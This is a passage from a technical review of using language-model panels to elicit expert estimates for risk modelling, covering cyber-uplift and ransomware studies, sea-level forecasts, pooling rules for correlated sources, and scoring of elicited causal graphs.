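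| Benchmark | Correlation with true scores | Average error, points | Error from guessing the other agents' mean | Correlation with names hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BountyBench | 0.97 / 0.95 | 5.7 / 6.1 | 12.3 | 0.30 |
| Cybench | 0.97 / 0.98 | 4.5 / 4.9 | 20.0 | −0.22 |
| CyberGym | 0.91 / 0.93 | 5.6 / 4.9 | 16.7 | −0.40 |

The BountyBench correlations overstate the panels' accuracy. Agents repair far more software flaws than they detect, so predicting only the average for each type of task gives a correlation of 0.79. Within a single type of task, the panels' correlation was 0.71, which is the figure to compare with the 0.30 in the last column.

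For that column, the panel saw only numbers, without the names of the agents or the benchmark. The negative values arise because a panel that knows nothing about the hidden agent will guess near the average of the visible scores, and hiding a high score lowers that average. The guesses are therefore lowest when the true score is highest. Most of the accuracy returned once the panel learned the agents' names, but a description of the benchmark alone barely helped.

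The panels evidently combine the supplied scores with the language model's prior information about the agents' relative strength. The resulting estimates can still be wrong. One panelist ranked GPT-4o between o3-mini (22.5%) and Claude Opus 4 (38%) and estimated its Cybench score at 30%, but the actual score was 12.5%.

Some of the Cybench descriptions also revealed part of the answer. One mentions Gemini 1.5 Pro's "lower success", and another the "higher success rate" of Claude 4 Opus. But the correlations were still above 0.9 for CyberGym, whose descriptions don't mention results, so these hints can't be the whole explanation.

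Memorization doesn't explain the panels' accuracy either. BountyBench and CyberGym came out after both models' training data ended. An early version of Cybench came out before then, so Lorenz and Fritz asked the models to recall its scores without seeing any others. The average error was 18.9 points for GPT-5.1 and 13.4 for Opus 4.1, about four and three times the panels' errors. For agents whose scores came out after the training data ended, the panels' errors were 5.3 and 6.7 points, slightly higher than for all agents, but the difference could be due to chance.

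These tests used a single round with no mediator. They are good evidence that a language model can fill in a missing entry in a table of related results, but they don't show whether feedback and revision make the estimates more accurate.

### Accurate guesses with ranges that are too narrow

The panelists' plausible ranges contained the true score 39% to 80% of the time, depending on the benchmark. Lorenz and Fritz warn against treating these ranges as calibrated intervals, so an analyst has no usable measure of uncertainty.

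Estimates can correlate highly with the true values even when their uncertainty ranges are poor. Cybench scores run from 5% to 93%, so an error of five points hardly affects the correlation, but it matters much more for a range. If the errors are normally distributed and average five points in size, a 90% range has to extend about ten points on either side of the best guess. A range that extends only three points on either side contains the true value less than 40% of the time.

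The supplied scores help the panel make its best guess but not set the range around it. An agent that is better than one scoring 22% and worse than one scoring 38% probably scores in between, so the guess can't be far off if the ranking is right. But the panel can't learn from these scores how often it gets the ranking wrong. It would need feedback on its earlier guesses.

Interpolation also requires known values on both sides of the unknown one. On CyberGym, the largest errors came when the hidden agent was better than every agent the panel could see. An analyst estimating the share of high-capability attackers after a release likewise has no scores from comparable releases to interpolate between. Even a five-point error would change the projected losses in the ransomware model by about $340,000 a year.

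### Two human groups that disagreed about malware

In the first human study, *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) asked cybersecurity experts to estimate the probability that a criminal group using AI would succeed in developing malware. The experts did this for each of five Cybench tasks, assuming that task was the hardest the AI could solve. The researchers told them that the probability without AI was 25%. The experts worked in two separate groups under the IDEA protocol, with 15 minutes per task.

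Group A reasoned that many criminals lack technical skill and would gain a lot from such an AI. Group B thought that tidy exercises are weak evidence about the messy work of building real malware, and gave lower estimates. Lorenz and Fritz calculate an average difference of 16.6 points between the groups. Their GPT-5.1 panel differed from Group A by only 5.0 points, and their Opus 4.1 panel by 12.8. For the hardest task, the four panels' estimates ranged from 38% to 82%.

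GPT-5.1 was therefore closer to Group A than Group B was. But it must then have differed from Group B by at least 11.6 points on average, so its apparent accuracy depends on which humans it is compared with. The groups were also very small, and for the third task the published table contains final estimates from three people in Group A and two in Group B. Murray and colleagues excluded the answers of two experts who had misread the question.

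All four panels gave higher probabilities for harder tasks, which Lorenz and Fritz count as appropriate sensitivity to difficulty. The order of the questions could also have produced this pattern, because the tasks ran from easiest to hardest. Some human participants said they felt drawn to raise their estimate each time, and the model panelists could see their own earlier answers.

### Estimating the number of attackers

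In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) had nine experts estimate ten quantities in a model of ransomware attacks, for AI at five levels of capability. Lorenz and Fritz repeated the exercise with panels of language models. (Fritz is also one of the many co-authors of the original study.) The language models' estimates were close to the human medians for probabilities but not for counts. The table shows the final medians for the most capable AI. The last row is the product of the two above it.

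| Quantity | Without AI | Human experts | GPT-5.1 panel | Opus 4.1 panel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of attackers | 10 | 30 | 27 | 175 |
| Attempts per attacker per year | 200 | 400 | 310 | 900 |
| Attempts per year | 2,000 | 12,000 | 8,370 | 157,500 |

Because expected losses are proportional to the number of attempts, the Opus 4.1 panel's answers imply losses 13 times those implied by the human experts' answers and 19 times those implied by GPT-5.1's, all else equal. Unlike probabilities, counts can exceed one, and the human experts also disagreed more about counts.

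The panelists' written reasons don't explain the gap. In the final round, every panelist in both model panels named a non-technical limit on growth, such as law enforcement. One panel still expected the number of attackers to nearly triple, and the other expected it to rise more than seventeenfold. Lorenz and Fritz sorted 1,862 human and model rationales by the kinds of argument they contained. The kinds of argument accounted for less than 2% of the variation in estimated uplift, beyond what the panel and the question already explained. Sensible-sounding reasons are therefore weak evidence for the estimates they accompany.

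In the original ransomware study, Murray and colleagues also ran a panel of five personas using Claude Sonnet 4.5. Its probabilities were close to the human experts' too, but on quantities such as the number of attackers, it often predicted much less uplift than the experts did and expressed less uncertainty. Although Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4.5 come from the same company, they differed from the same experts in opposite directions, so no single correction would have fixed both.

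### One ransom question with two readings

Another gap between the panels came from the wording of a question. The experts' worksheet listed a 30% payment rate among victims and an average payment of $550,000, followed by a question about the mean ransom across all successful attacks. That could mean the average among victims who pay, which is $550,000, or the average over all victims, including those who pay nothing, which is 0.30 × $550,000 = $165,000.

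The human experts gave the average among victims who pay, and so did one panelist in each model panel. The other four in each panel started from $165,000. One of them, running on GPT-5.1, took the wording to include victims who pay nothing, so it multiplied the amount by the probability of payment from an earlier step. If the risk model already includes that step, the probability is counted twice. In the ransomware example, this would reduce the average payment from $500,000 to $125,000 and the projected increase in losses from $1.35 million to $0.34 million, and the system would be released.

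The mediator's feedback then made the Opus 4.1 panel worse. The mediator reported that estimates for the least capable AI ranged from $170,000 to $575,000, with a mean of $254,000, and that one expert was notably higher. That expert, the only one using the intended reading, cut its estimate from $575,000 to $275,000 and explained, "I was an outlier on the high side for ransom." The corresponding GPT-5.1 panelist kept its estimate and suggested that the others had confused the size of the ransom with the chance of payment.

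None of the Opus 4.1 panel's written reasons mentioned the $165,000. Lorenz and Fritz found it in the reasoning traces, the text a model generates before its answer. They examined this question closely because the model panels disagreed with the humans. Without a human panel, an analyst would have seen four out of five panelists agreeing on a figure less than a third of the intended one.

Lorenz and Fritz then reworded the question to say that the amount was conditional on payment. For the least capable AI, every panelist's first estimate was then within 6% of $550,000. The Opus 4.1 panel's ransom estimates still rose faster with AI capability than the human experts' did, with a first-round median of $1 million for the most capable AI, compared with the experts' $750,000. That difference reflects a view about uplift, so rewording the question would not remove it.

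### Ice sheets

In *Ice sheet contributions to future sea-level rise from structured expert judgment*, Bamber, Oppenheimer and colleagues (2019) elicited forecasts from 22 specialists. A questionnaire item quoted in *Foundational Aspects for Incorporating Dependencies in Copula-Based Bayesian Networks* asks for 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles of the sea-level rise from each of three processes in Greenland: accumulation, run-off and discharge. Lorenz and Fritz put the same kinds of question to panels of five language-model glaciology personas and compared these panels with random groups of five drawn from the 14 usable human workbooks.

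Under strong warming, the human median for sea-level rise in 2050 was 120 mm, while both model medians were about 65 mm. For 2300, GPT-5.1's median was still about half the human median, while Opus 4.1's was close to the human median and 2.6 times GPT-5.1's. The models may have seen this study in training, but their medians were so far apart that they were clearly not just repeating it.

The comparison focuses mainly on medians, but planners particularly need the upper end of the range. Bamber and colleagues put the 95th percentile for 2200 at 7.5 metres under 5°C of warming.

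Lorenz and Fritz also reran the GPT-5.1 panel with measurements made after the original study. For each ice sheet, the new data put the departure from the 2000–2010 trend in ice loss within the margin of error. GPT-5.1's medians fell by 11% to 28%. A fall makes sense if the panel had expected ice loss to be speeding up by the time of the new measurements. The test shows that an analyst can update an old elicitation in minutes. It doesn't show whether the update is accurate, and Lorenz and Fritz don't claim that the fall was the right size.

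### Revision and false consensus

Human experts revise their estimates after discussion because someone else may know something they don't. Panelists running on one language model all have the same training, so they mostly learn from feedback what the majority thinks. On the ransomware questions, feedback cut the average difference between personas from 2.4 points to 0.5. Lorenz and Fritz therefore recommend using the first-round spread as a sign of uncertainty, along with disagreement between different language models. In the original ransomware study, Murray and colleagues found that a second round made no significant difference to the quality of their model panel's estimates, and dropped it.

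In a larger experiment, groups of language models reached full agreement more often than human groups did. *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task* (Shao, 2026) replayed the discussions of 100 human groups about a logic puzzle, in which they had to decide which cards to turn over to test a rule. Each person was replaced with a language-model agent that started from that person's first answer. In the 45 groups where every human had spoken, 51% of the human groups ended in full agreement, compared with 85% of the model groups in ordinary chat mode and 96% with reasoning on.

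Shao then disguised the puzzle so that the models couldn't rely on its well-known solution. With reasoning on, 99% of the groups still reached full agreement, and 74% of all groups agreed on a wrong answer. Most of the agreement didn't require discussion, since 91% of the reasoning groups were unanimous on the original puzzle even when the agents couldn't see one another's messages. The puzzle had one right answer, so these percentages won't carry over to probability estimates, but the ransom question shows the same kind of failure.

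Language models can also make mistakes when they revise their judgements without a group. A test in the summer of 2025 examined whether a language model could serve as a "straw man expert", whose answers human experts would compare with their own. Ten models worked alone through SHELF's questions about the length of the largest living giant squid and about how much cleaner air would reduce deaths in the UK. Each model answered five times and had to rely on a supplied dossier. All the initial judgements were coherent. When SHELF's procedure had the models check and revise these judgements, about half of them sometimes changed their numbers in a way that contradicted their own reasoning, and one did so consistently. The final medians for the squid ranged from about 12 to 18 metres. The test assessed coherence, so it doesn't show which median was closest to the true length.

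### Personas and base models

The choice of language model matters more than the choice of personas. In the first round of the ransomware replication, estimates from the same persona on two different models differed by 4.8 points on average, twice the difference between personas on one model. After feedback, the difference between models was 4.4 points and the difference between personas was 0.5, so nearly all the remaining variation came from the model. For the malware questions, Lorenz and Fritz also replaced the five security experts with five identical superforecasters. This changed the estimates by an average of 3.0 points for GPT-5.1 and 1.9 for Opus 4.1, much less than the 16.6-point difference between the human groups.

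He, Zhou and colleagues (2026) saw a similar pattern in *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree*, where language models labelled transcripts of tutoring sessions. Agreement between two sets of labels depended more on the underlying model than on the persona, so the researchers used models from different companies to get more varied answers.

Giving a model a detailed persona does not make it answer like a particular expert either. In *A Framework for Using and Evaluating LLMs as Surrogate Experts*, Giarimpampa, Meier and colleagues (2026) surveyed six professionals who monitor company networks for attacks. They then gave six language models each professional's role, industry and other background, and told the models to answer as that person. The models' answers had little in common with the professionals'. The humans disagreed widely, while the models tended towards moderate answers that resembled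 general best practice. The researchers also asked models to reproduce the results of an annual industry survey from 2017 to 2025, and none of them matched how practitioners' answers had changed. The study used old models, such as GPT-4o and Llama 3, and its questions were mostly about workplace practice, so it is only indirect evidence about probability estimates from current models.

Jackson and colleagues are more positive about personas and cite earlier evidence that they improve answers. The two views are compatible, because telling panelists to answer as security experts could make each one more accurate without making them differ from one another. To learn how much the estimate depends on the source, an analyst should still change the model before adding personas.

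### What agreement with experts proves

When a model panel agrees with a human panel, their errors are similar, but both could be large. In the malware study, the two human groups differed by 16.6 points on average, so at least one of them must have been wrong by an average of 8.3 points or more. GPT-5.1's estimates differed from Group A's by 5.0 points on average, so that was its average error if Group A was exactly right. If Group B was exactly right, GPT-5.1's average error was between 11.6 and 21.6 points. As Jackson and colleagues point out, disagreement between groups of experts makes the human baseline uncertain.

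Agreement can also come from a shared starting point. The human experts and the models all saw the 25% baseline for malware, and the experts' final estimates for the easiest task ranged only from 25.5% to 30%. Anyone who added a few points to the baseline would have agreed with them. Agreement is more informative when estimates have to move far from the supplied figure. Lorenz and Fritz found the largest gaps between models and experts in those cases, such as the number of attackers with the most capable AI and the ice sheets in later centuries.

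In the malware and ransomware studies, at least, GPT-5.1 and Opus 4.1 probably did not copy the experts' answers, because both studies appeared after the models' training cutoffs. Their probabilities were still similar to the experts', so the models are useful for writing a first draft of a risk model, or for finding an ambiguous question before a human panel spends weeks on it.

One model panel estimated 27 attackers and another estimated 175, so at least one is badly wrong. The human experts' estimate of 30 doesn't show which, because the experts could be wrong too. Seed questions, which have known answers, would test the model panels without assuming that the human experts are right. Bamber and colleagues used them to score and weight their specialists, whereas Lorenz and Fritz gave every model panelist equal weight.

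## Combining answers that share the same errors

An analyst with several distributions for the same quantity needs a rule for merging them. Lorenz and Fritz used one of the simplest rules, giving every panelist equal weight. The rules differ mainly in how much they reduce uncertainty as answers are added, and the right reduction depends on how much the sources share the same errors.

### Pooling rules

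A linear pool is the weighted average of the sources' probability densities:

*f*(*x*) = Σ *w*ᵢ *f*ᵢ(*x*), with weights *w*ᵢ that add up to one.

Averaging the sources' probability distributions gives a pooled distribution whose variance is the average of their variances plus the variance of their means. Disagreement between the means therefore widens the pool, but agreement never reduces its variance below the sources' average. Because this method doesn't treat a second answer as extra evidence, it requires no assumption about how the sources depend on each other. If they are independent, the pool is wider than necessary.

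Quantile averaging takes the average of the sources' values at each probability level *p*:

*Q*(*p*) = Σ *w*ᵢ *Q*ᵢ(*p*).

For normal distributions, the result is a normal distribution with the average mean and the average standard deviation, however much the sources disagree. If each source's stated uncertainty is correct, this standard deviation is right when all the errors are identical and too large otherwise.

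A logarithmic pool multiplies the densities and rescales the result:

*f*(*x*) ∝ Π *f*ᵢ(*x*)^*w*ᵢ.

If the weights add up to one, pooling identical answers returns the same answer. If every weight is one, each answer counts as independent evidence, and for normal distributions the precisions (one divided by the variance) add up. Zou and Liu prove that setting every weight to one gives the exact posterior if the sources' errors are normal and independent and the analyst starts from a flat prior.

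Suppose two language models give normal distributions for the share of high-capability attackers, with means of 0.3 and 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.1 each. The analyst then asks each model ten times and gets the same answer every time. All the rules for combining the answers give a mean of 0.4, but they differ on the probability that the share is below 0.35, the range in which the system meets the $1 million limit.

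| Rule | Standard deviation, 2 answers | Probability below 0.35 | Standard deviation, 20 answers | Probability below 0.35 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear pool | 0.14 | 38% | 0.14 | 38% |
| Quantile averaging | 0.10 | 31% | 0.10 | 31% |
| Logarithmic, weights add up to one | 0.10 | 31% | 0.10 | 31% |
| Logarithmic, every weight one | 0.07 | 24% | 0.02 | 1% |

In the last row, repeating the question has nearly ruled out release without adding any information.

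### The effective number of sources

Suppose *k* sources have errors with the same variance *v*, and each pair of errors has correlation *r*. The average of their answers then has error variance *v*(1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)/*k*. The average of *n* independent sources would have error variance *v*/*n*. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of sources:

*n* = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*).

As the number of answers, *k*, grows, the equivalent number of independent answers, *n*, approaches 1/*r* but never exceeds it, where *r* is the correlation between the answers' errors. Twenty answers with an error correlation of 0.95 are equivalent to 20/19.05, or about 1.05, independent answers, and averaging them reduces the typical error by only 2.4%.

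Research on combining dependent sources is much older than language models. In *Combining Probability Distributions from Dependent Information Sources*, Winkler (1981) developed a pooling model that allows for dependence between sources and found that the pooled result was quite sensitive to that dependence. In *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, Clemen and Winkler (1985) showed that a set of dependent sources is equivalent to a smaller number of independent ones.

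The formula also gives the weights for a logarithmic pool. For equally accurate sources with normally distributed, equally correlated errors, each weight should be 1/(1 + (*k* − 1)*r*), so that the weights add up to the effective number of sources. Giving every source a weight of one is correct only when *r* is zero.

### Twenty answers no better than one

Zou and Liu measured *r* for elicited priors. They subtracted the true regression coefficients (or, for real data, estimates from the full dataset) from the centres that language models gave, then correlated these errors across coefficients. The average correlations were 0.93 to 0.99 among all answers to the same prompt, 0.89 to 0.99 between Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, and 0.92 to 0.99 across different wordings.

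They also asked Flash-Lite for 20 answers per problem. On the diabetes data, the distance between the average answer and the true coefficients was 0.72 with either one answer or 20. On the partly simulated California data, it was 1.15 with one answer and 1.16 with 20. AutoElicit's approach of averaging over many wordings of the prompt did little better. With 60 answers to 20 wordings, the average was slightly closer to the truth than with the original prompt on the diabetes data, but farther away on the California and New York data.

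Each correlation comes from only six to ten coefficients, so some are imprecise. For Opus 4.7 and Flash-Lite on the diabetes data, the 95% interval is 0.66 to 0.99. Zou and Liu also didn't compare two frontier models. On the California data, much of the shared error came from confusing a feature's effect alone with its effect when the other features are held fixed. After Zou and Liu removed that component, the correlations between models fell from 0.96–0.99 to 0.09–0.78. Averaging different models would therefore be more useful without this confusion.

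### A shared bias in a logarithmic pool

Zou and Liu's pooling theorem also covers answers with a shared bias. Suppose each answer equals the truth plus a shared bias *b* and its own random error, which has standard deviation *s*, and that *s* is also the answer's stated uncertainty. A logarithmic pool of *K* answers, each with weight one, has a standard deviation of *s*/√*K*. As *K* grows, the pool's centre approaches the truth plus *b*, so it typically lies *b*√*K*/*s* pooled standard deviations from the truth. The table shows the case where *b* equals *s*.

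| Answers pooled | Pool's standard deviation | Distance from truth, in the pool's standard deviations | Chance that the 90% interval contains the truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | *s* | 1.0 | 74% |
| 5 | 0.45*s* | 2.2 | 28% |
| 20 | 0.22*s* | 4.5 | 0.2% |

If the true share of high-capability attackers is 0.3, and *b* and *s* are both 0.1, a pool of 20 answers will be centred near 0.40 with a 90% interval of about 0.36 to 0.44. The whole interval is above 0.35, so the analyst would confidently hold back the system even though its true effect, $0.68 million a year, is within the limit.

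Real answers followed the same pattern. As the number of Flash-Lite answers rose from one to 20, the share of true coefficients inside the pool's 90% intervals fell from 76% to 10% on the diabetes data and from 42% to 0% on the California data. The share did not drop like this when the intervals came from a normal curve with the linear pool's mean and variance.

A more careful pooling method assumes that each model has its own bias, so repeated answers from one model can't reduce the uncertainty below what the differences between models imply. In Zou and Liu's simulation, this kept coverage at 90% when the analyst knew how much models typically differ. When the analyst had to estimate that from only two models, coverage fell to 68% with ten answers. No rule that uses only the models' answers can remove a bias they all share.

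### Errors shared by different models

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families on judging whether one sentence follows from another and on similar tasks. On the main dataset, the average error correlation was 0.39, which made the nine models equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% if their errors had been independent. Choosing models from different companies barely helped, because the three most correlated pairs each combined models from different families, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro at 0.60. Asking for step-by-step reasoning raised the average correlation to 0.46.

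The company behind a model mattered more in *SynthAVE* (2026), where 21 combinations of model and prompt checked product labels. The correlation between errors was 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 between families. The 21 combinations were worth only about 2.6 independent votes, although the panel did better than any single member. In *Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs* (2026), five models were worth about 1.6 independent votes.

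These studies used classification tasks, where each answer is either right or wrong. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, instead asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for probabilities on 568 resolved Metaculus questions and found an average error correlation of 0.77. Part of this correlation comes from defining an error as the stated probability minus the outcome (1 or 0). If two forecasters correctly give a fair coin a 50% chance of heads, both miss by half in the same direction on every toss, so their errors have a correlation of 1 although neither made a mistake. But the correlation leaves out any bias that is the same on every question, and all three models overestimated the chance of "yes", by 7 to 14 percentage points on average.

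*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found that errors were substantially more correlated among accurate models and among models from the same developer. The errors of more capable models may therefore not be more independent.

### Human panels also share errors

Kallen and Cooke (2002), in *Expert Aggregation with Dependence*, examined 28 panels of human experts who had answered seed questions. They recorded whether each expert's median was above or below the true value, and correlated the results between experts. They could reject independence in about half of the panels, mostly those with many seed questions, so the other panels may have had too few questions to reveal dependence. The average correlation was 0.55 among eight experts in a dispersion study for nuclear regulators, and 0.32 among five investment managers forecasting office rents.

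The table applies the formula to both kinds of panel. The studies define errors differently, so the comparison is rough.

| Panel | Sources | Average error correlation | Effective number | Limit with unlimited sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated answers, at *r* = 0.95 | 20 | 0.95 | 1.05 | 1.05 |
| Models in Spiro | 3 | 0.77 | 1.2 | 1.3 |
| Human dispersion experts | 8 | 0.55 | 1.6 | 1.8 |
| Models classifying software packages | 5 | 0.52 | 1.6 | 1.9 |
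| Models in Kohli | 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 | 2.6 |
| Models and prompts in *SynthAVE* | 21 | 0.36 | 2.6 | 2.8 |
| Human investment managers | 5 | 0.32 | 2.2 | 3.1 |

Answers from different models therefore don't clearly share more errors than answers from human experts, but repeated answers from one model clearly do. However, Kohli estimates that ten human annotators are equivalent to 4.0 to 5.8 independent ones on the same tasks. That comparison favours people because it treats the answer chosen by most of the 100 annotators as correct, so it doesn't count mistakes that most of them shared.

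Correcting for the average correlation does not reliably help. Kallen and Cooke tested Jouini and Clemen's method, which builds this correlation into the pool. On the dispersion panel, its calibration score was 0.0001, compared with 0.15 for equal weights, and its distributions were far narrower. It also scored worse than equal weights on the office rents, with 0.02 against 0.12.

### Weighting models by performance

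*Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement* (Zheng and Zhang, July 2026) adapts Cooke's method to language models. Zheng and Zhang asked each model for a probability for every option on exam-style multiple-choice questions from two benchmarks, MMLU and the harder MMLU-Pro. They used a fifth of the questions in each subject as seed questions and, for each model, averaged the logarithm of the probability it gave to the correct answers. A model with average *S*ᵢ gets the weight exp(*S*ᵢ)/Σ exp(*S*ⱼ) in a linear pool.

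The table shows their results for seven models of mixed quality. A confident error is a wrong answer with a probability above 70%.

| Method | Correct, MMLU | Correct, MMLU-Pro | Confident errors, MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best single model | 93.5% | 88.0% | 3.3% |
| Equal weights | 92.1% | 83.8% | 1.8% |
| Performance weights | 94.3% | 87.8% | 1.8% |

On the harder benchmark, weighting models by performance recovered the accuracy lost with equal weights. It did not beat the accuracy of the best single model, but it made fewer confident errors. Accuracy rose from 85.9% with five seed questions per subject to 87.4% with fifty. When three strong models were combined, the choice of weights mattered much less.

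Despite its name, this "Cooke weighting" is quite different from the Classical Model. It has no calibration test or cut-off, so even a weak model keeps some weight, although the strongest models got most of the weight in the seven-model panel. For example, two models with average log scores of −0.4 and −0.8 would get weights of 60% and 40%. The weights also ignore dependence between models. If the analyst adds an exact copy of the weaker model, the two copies together get 57%, more than the better model.

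The results are weak evidence about risk estimates. The benchmarks' questions and answers are public, so the models may have memorized some of them, and picking one of four to ten options doesn't test the tails of a distribution. Kohli's results are also less encouraging, because weighting models by accuracy raised the panel's score on the main dataset only from 72.0% to 72.2%. The panel would have scored about 94% if the models' errors had been independent.

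### When another source adds information

Suppose the best source so far has typical error *a*, and a new one has a larger typical error *b*. If neither is biased on average, giving the new source some weight reduces the error only if the correlation between their errors is below *a*/*b*. A source with twice the typical error can therefore help if the correlation is below 0.5. If the two sources' errors are independent, giving this new source a weight of 20% cuts the error by 11%, but weighting the two equally raises it by 12%.

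By this rule, replacing a model can be better than adding one. On the California data, the newer Gemini 3 Flash was 0.67 from the true coefficients and Opus 4.7 was 1.10 away, a ratio of 0.61. Their errors had a correlation of 0.96, which is higher than that ratio, so mixing in answers from Opus would have made the Gemini estimate worse.

An analyst often can't estimate the correlation between sources at all. *Robust Aggregation of Correlated Information* (de Oliveira, Ishii and Lin, 2023) shows that, for decisions with two possible states and two actions, using a single source and ignoring the rest gives the best result that can be guaranteed whatever the correlation. An example is deciding whether to release a system when losses may or may not exceed a limit. But the proof assumes that the decision-maker knows how reliable each source is by itself, which is rarely true for estimates of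 uplift.

A human expert adds the most when they know something that isn't in the models' training data, such as an insurer's unpublished claims. Otherwise, the expert may share the models' errors, because the models learned from what people wrote. Spiro found that before ChatGPT's release, the Metaculus crowd's average errors in five subject areas correlated at 0.87 with the models' errors. Five areas are too few for a firm conclusion, but the result is a reason not to assume that people and models err independently. The analyst should get the experts' estimates before showing them any model's answer.

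Direct data on the quantity has sampling error, which shrinks as more data is collected. If the true share is 0.3, an estimate from tracing 20 randomly chosen attempts has a standard error of about 0.1, and 80 attempts would halve it. Asking the same models for more answers would not reduce a shared bias of 0.1. Before release there are no attempts to trace, so the analyst can check for shared bias only on seed questions.

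## Tests of elicited causal graphs against reference graphs

Researchers usually score a language model's causal graph by comparing it with a published one, called the reference graph, which the benchmark treats as correct. They give the model the names of the variables in the reference graph and check the model's arrows against the published ones.

### Ways of asking for a graph

The most common method is to ask the model, for each pair of variables, whether A directly causes B and, in a separate question, whether B directly causes A. With *n* variables there are *n*(*n* − 1) ordered pairs, so 20 variables take 380 questions. A causal graph can't contain a loop, but the answers may produce one, either as arrows in both directions between two variables or as a longer cycle.

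A breadth-first method asks the language model once which variables have no causes in the set, then once per variable which others it directly affects. Twenty variables therefore take about 21 prompts. In the ransomware model, the first answer should be attacker capability and the second should be intrusion and encryption. One drawback, according to *Graph-of-Thoughts for LLM Causal Discovery with a Fairness-Pathway Case Study* (2026), is that the language model commits to each answer before moving on. The method also saves less work than the number of prompts suggests. *CauTion* (2026) counts decisions instead, and these still grow with the square of the number of variables, since every variable the language model leaves off a list is an arrow it has rejected.

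The analyst can also ask for the complete list of arrows in one reply. *Graph-of-Thoughts* goes a step further by combining several complete lists.

Language models judge the direction of an arrow more reliably than its existence, whichever method the analyst uses. Tench and Demeester (2026), in *Dynamic Expert-Guided Model-Averaging for Causal Discovery*, asked gpt-5-nano, a small OpenAI model, about each separately for pairs of variables on which statistical algorithms disagreed. Averaged over five networks, it was right 93% of the time about direction but only 66% of the time about whether any causal link, direct or indirect, existed. On a network about property investment, its accuracy on existence was 44%, worse than a coin flip.

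### Four scores

Precision is the share of the arrows the model reported that are in the reference graph. Recall is the share of the reference graph's arrows that the model reported. Researchers often combine the two into F1, which is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) and is high only when both are high.

Structural Hamming distance counts the changes needed to turn one graph into the other, where a change adds, removes or reverses an arrow. (Papers differ on reversals. Tench and Demeester count one as half an error.)

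Structural intervention distance, which Peters and Bühlmann proposed in 2013, counts the ordered pairs of variables for which an analyst using the elicited graph would wrongly estimate how changing the first variable affects the second. It assumes that the analyst has unlimited data and estimates each effect by comparing cases with the same values for the first variable's parents in that graph.

The table shows how one mistake in the ransomware graph, which has four arrows and 12 ordered pairs, changes each score.

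| Mistake | Precision | Recall | Hamming distance | Intervention distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra arrow from intrusion to payment | 80% | 100% | 1 | 0 |
| No arrow from capability to encryption | 100% | 75% | 1 | 1 |
| Arrow between capability and intrusion reversed | 75% | 75% | 1 | 6 |

The extra arrow does not increase the intervention distance, because unlimited data would show that its strength is zero. The reversed arrow leads to wrong estimates of every effect of capability or intrusion. The missing arrow scores only 1, although it changed the release decision in the ransomware example. The analyst in that example filled in probability tables instead of estimating effects from unlimited data, so a low intervention distance does not guarantee that an elicited model is reliable.

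### Why most reported arrows can be wrong

Suppose a graph has 20 variables and 25 arrows, and a language model correctly answers 90% of the questions about ordered pairs with an arrow (its sensitivity) and 90% of those about ordered pairs without one (its specificity). On average, it will find 22.5 of the 25 arrows. It will also report false arrows for 10% of the 355 ordered pairs without one, or 35.5 on average. Only 22.5 of the 58 reported arrows, or about 39%, are correct.

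Accuracy alone does not show this. The model in the example is right on 90% of pairs, but a model that always answered "no" would be right on 93%. Specificity would have to be about 99.3% for 90% of the reported arrows to be correct at the same sensitivity.

The share of reported arrows that are correct falls as graphs grow, because the number of pairs rises with the square of the number of variables while the number of arrows per variable usually stays small. In the four-variable ransomware graph, the same error rates would make 82% of reported arrows correct, so a good result on a small graph does not reliably predict a good result on a large one.

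If a second model with the same error rates but independent errors had to confirm each arrow, 85% of the arrows that both models accepted would be correct. But different models share many of their errors, so the real gain would be smaller.

### Early success and memorized graphs

*Causal Reasoning and Large Language Models* (Kıcıman and colleagues, 2023) started much of the interest in this method. In it, GPT-3 and GPT-4 beat the best statistical methods on several public datasets without the measurements those methods rely on. The paper also included a warning, recounted in *From Pre-training Corpora to Large Language Models* (Feng, Qu and colleagues, 2024), that GPT-4 could fill in 61% of the rest of the table for one of these benchmarks when given part of it.

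Amit Sharma, who co-wrote the 2023 paper, later worked on a more systematic test with Srivastava, Nagalapatti and colleagues. *Realizing LLMs' Causal Potential Requires Science-Grounded, Novel Benchmarks* (2025) tested how completely models such as GPT-4 could reproduce the popular graphs. In one test, the model was given only the graph's name and had to list the variables. In another, it was also given the variables and had to list the arrows. The table gives F1 scores.

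| Graph | Variables, from the name | Arrows, from the name and variables |
|---|---|---|
| Cancer | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Asia (lung disease) | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| Earthquake | 0.60 | 1.00 |
| Alarm (patient monitoring) | 1.00 | 0.49 |
| Child | 1.00 | 0.44 |
| Insurance | 0.06 | 0.36 |
| Four graphs published after training | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The first column is the better evidence of memorization, because a model can't infer all of Alarm's variables from the word "Alarm", but it could infer some arrows from the variables' names without having seen the graph. For the larger graphs, the models had evidently memorized some variable lists much better than the arrows.

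The zeros in the last row may partly reflect refusals or answers in the wrong format. Even a model that had never seen the new graphs should get a few arrows right from the variable names, and this model reached an F1 of 0.56 on the same Alzheimer's graph with breadth-first prompts.

The four new graphs cover Alzheimer's disease, bus delays in Sweden and two aspects of COVID-19. Breadth-first prompts, which had reached an F1 of 0.93 on Asia, scored between 0.31 and 0.60 on the three new graphs with 11 variables and 0.05 on the largest, which has 63 variables and 138 arrows. Asking pair by pair did worse on all three small graphs. On the smaller COVID-19 graph, for example, 90% of the arrows from breadth-first prompts were correct, compared with 26% of those from pairwise questions. With Llama 3.1, however, the pairwise questions did better.

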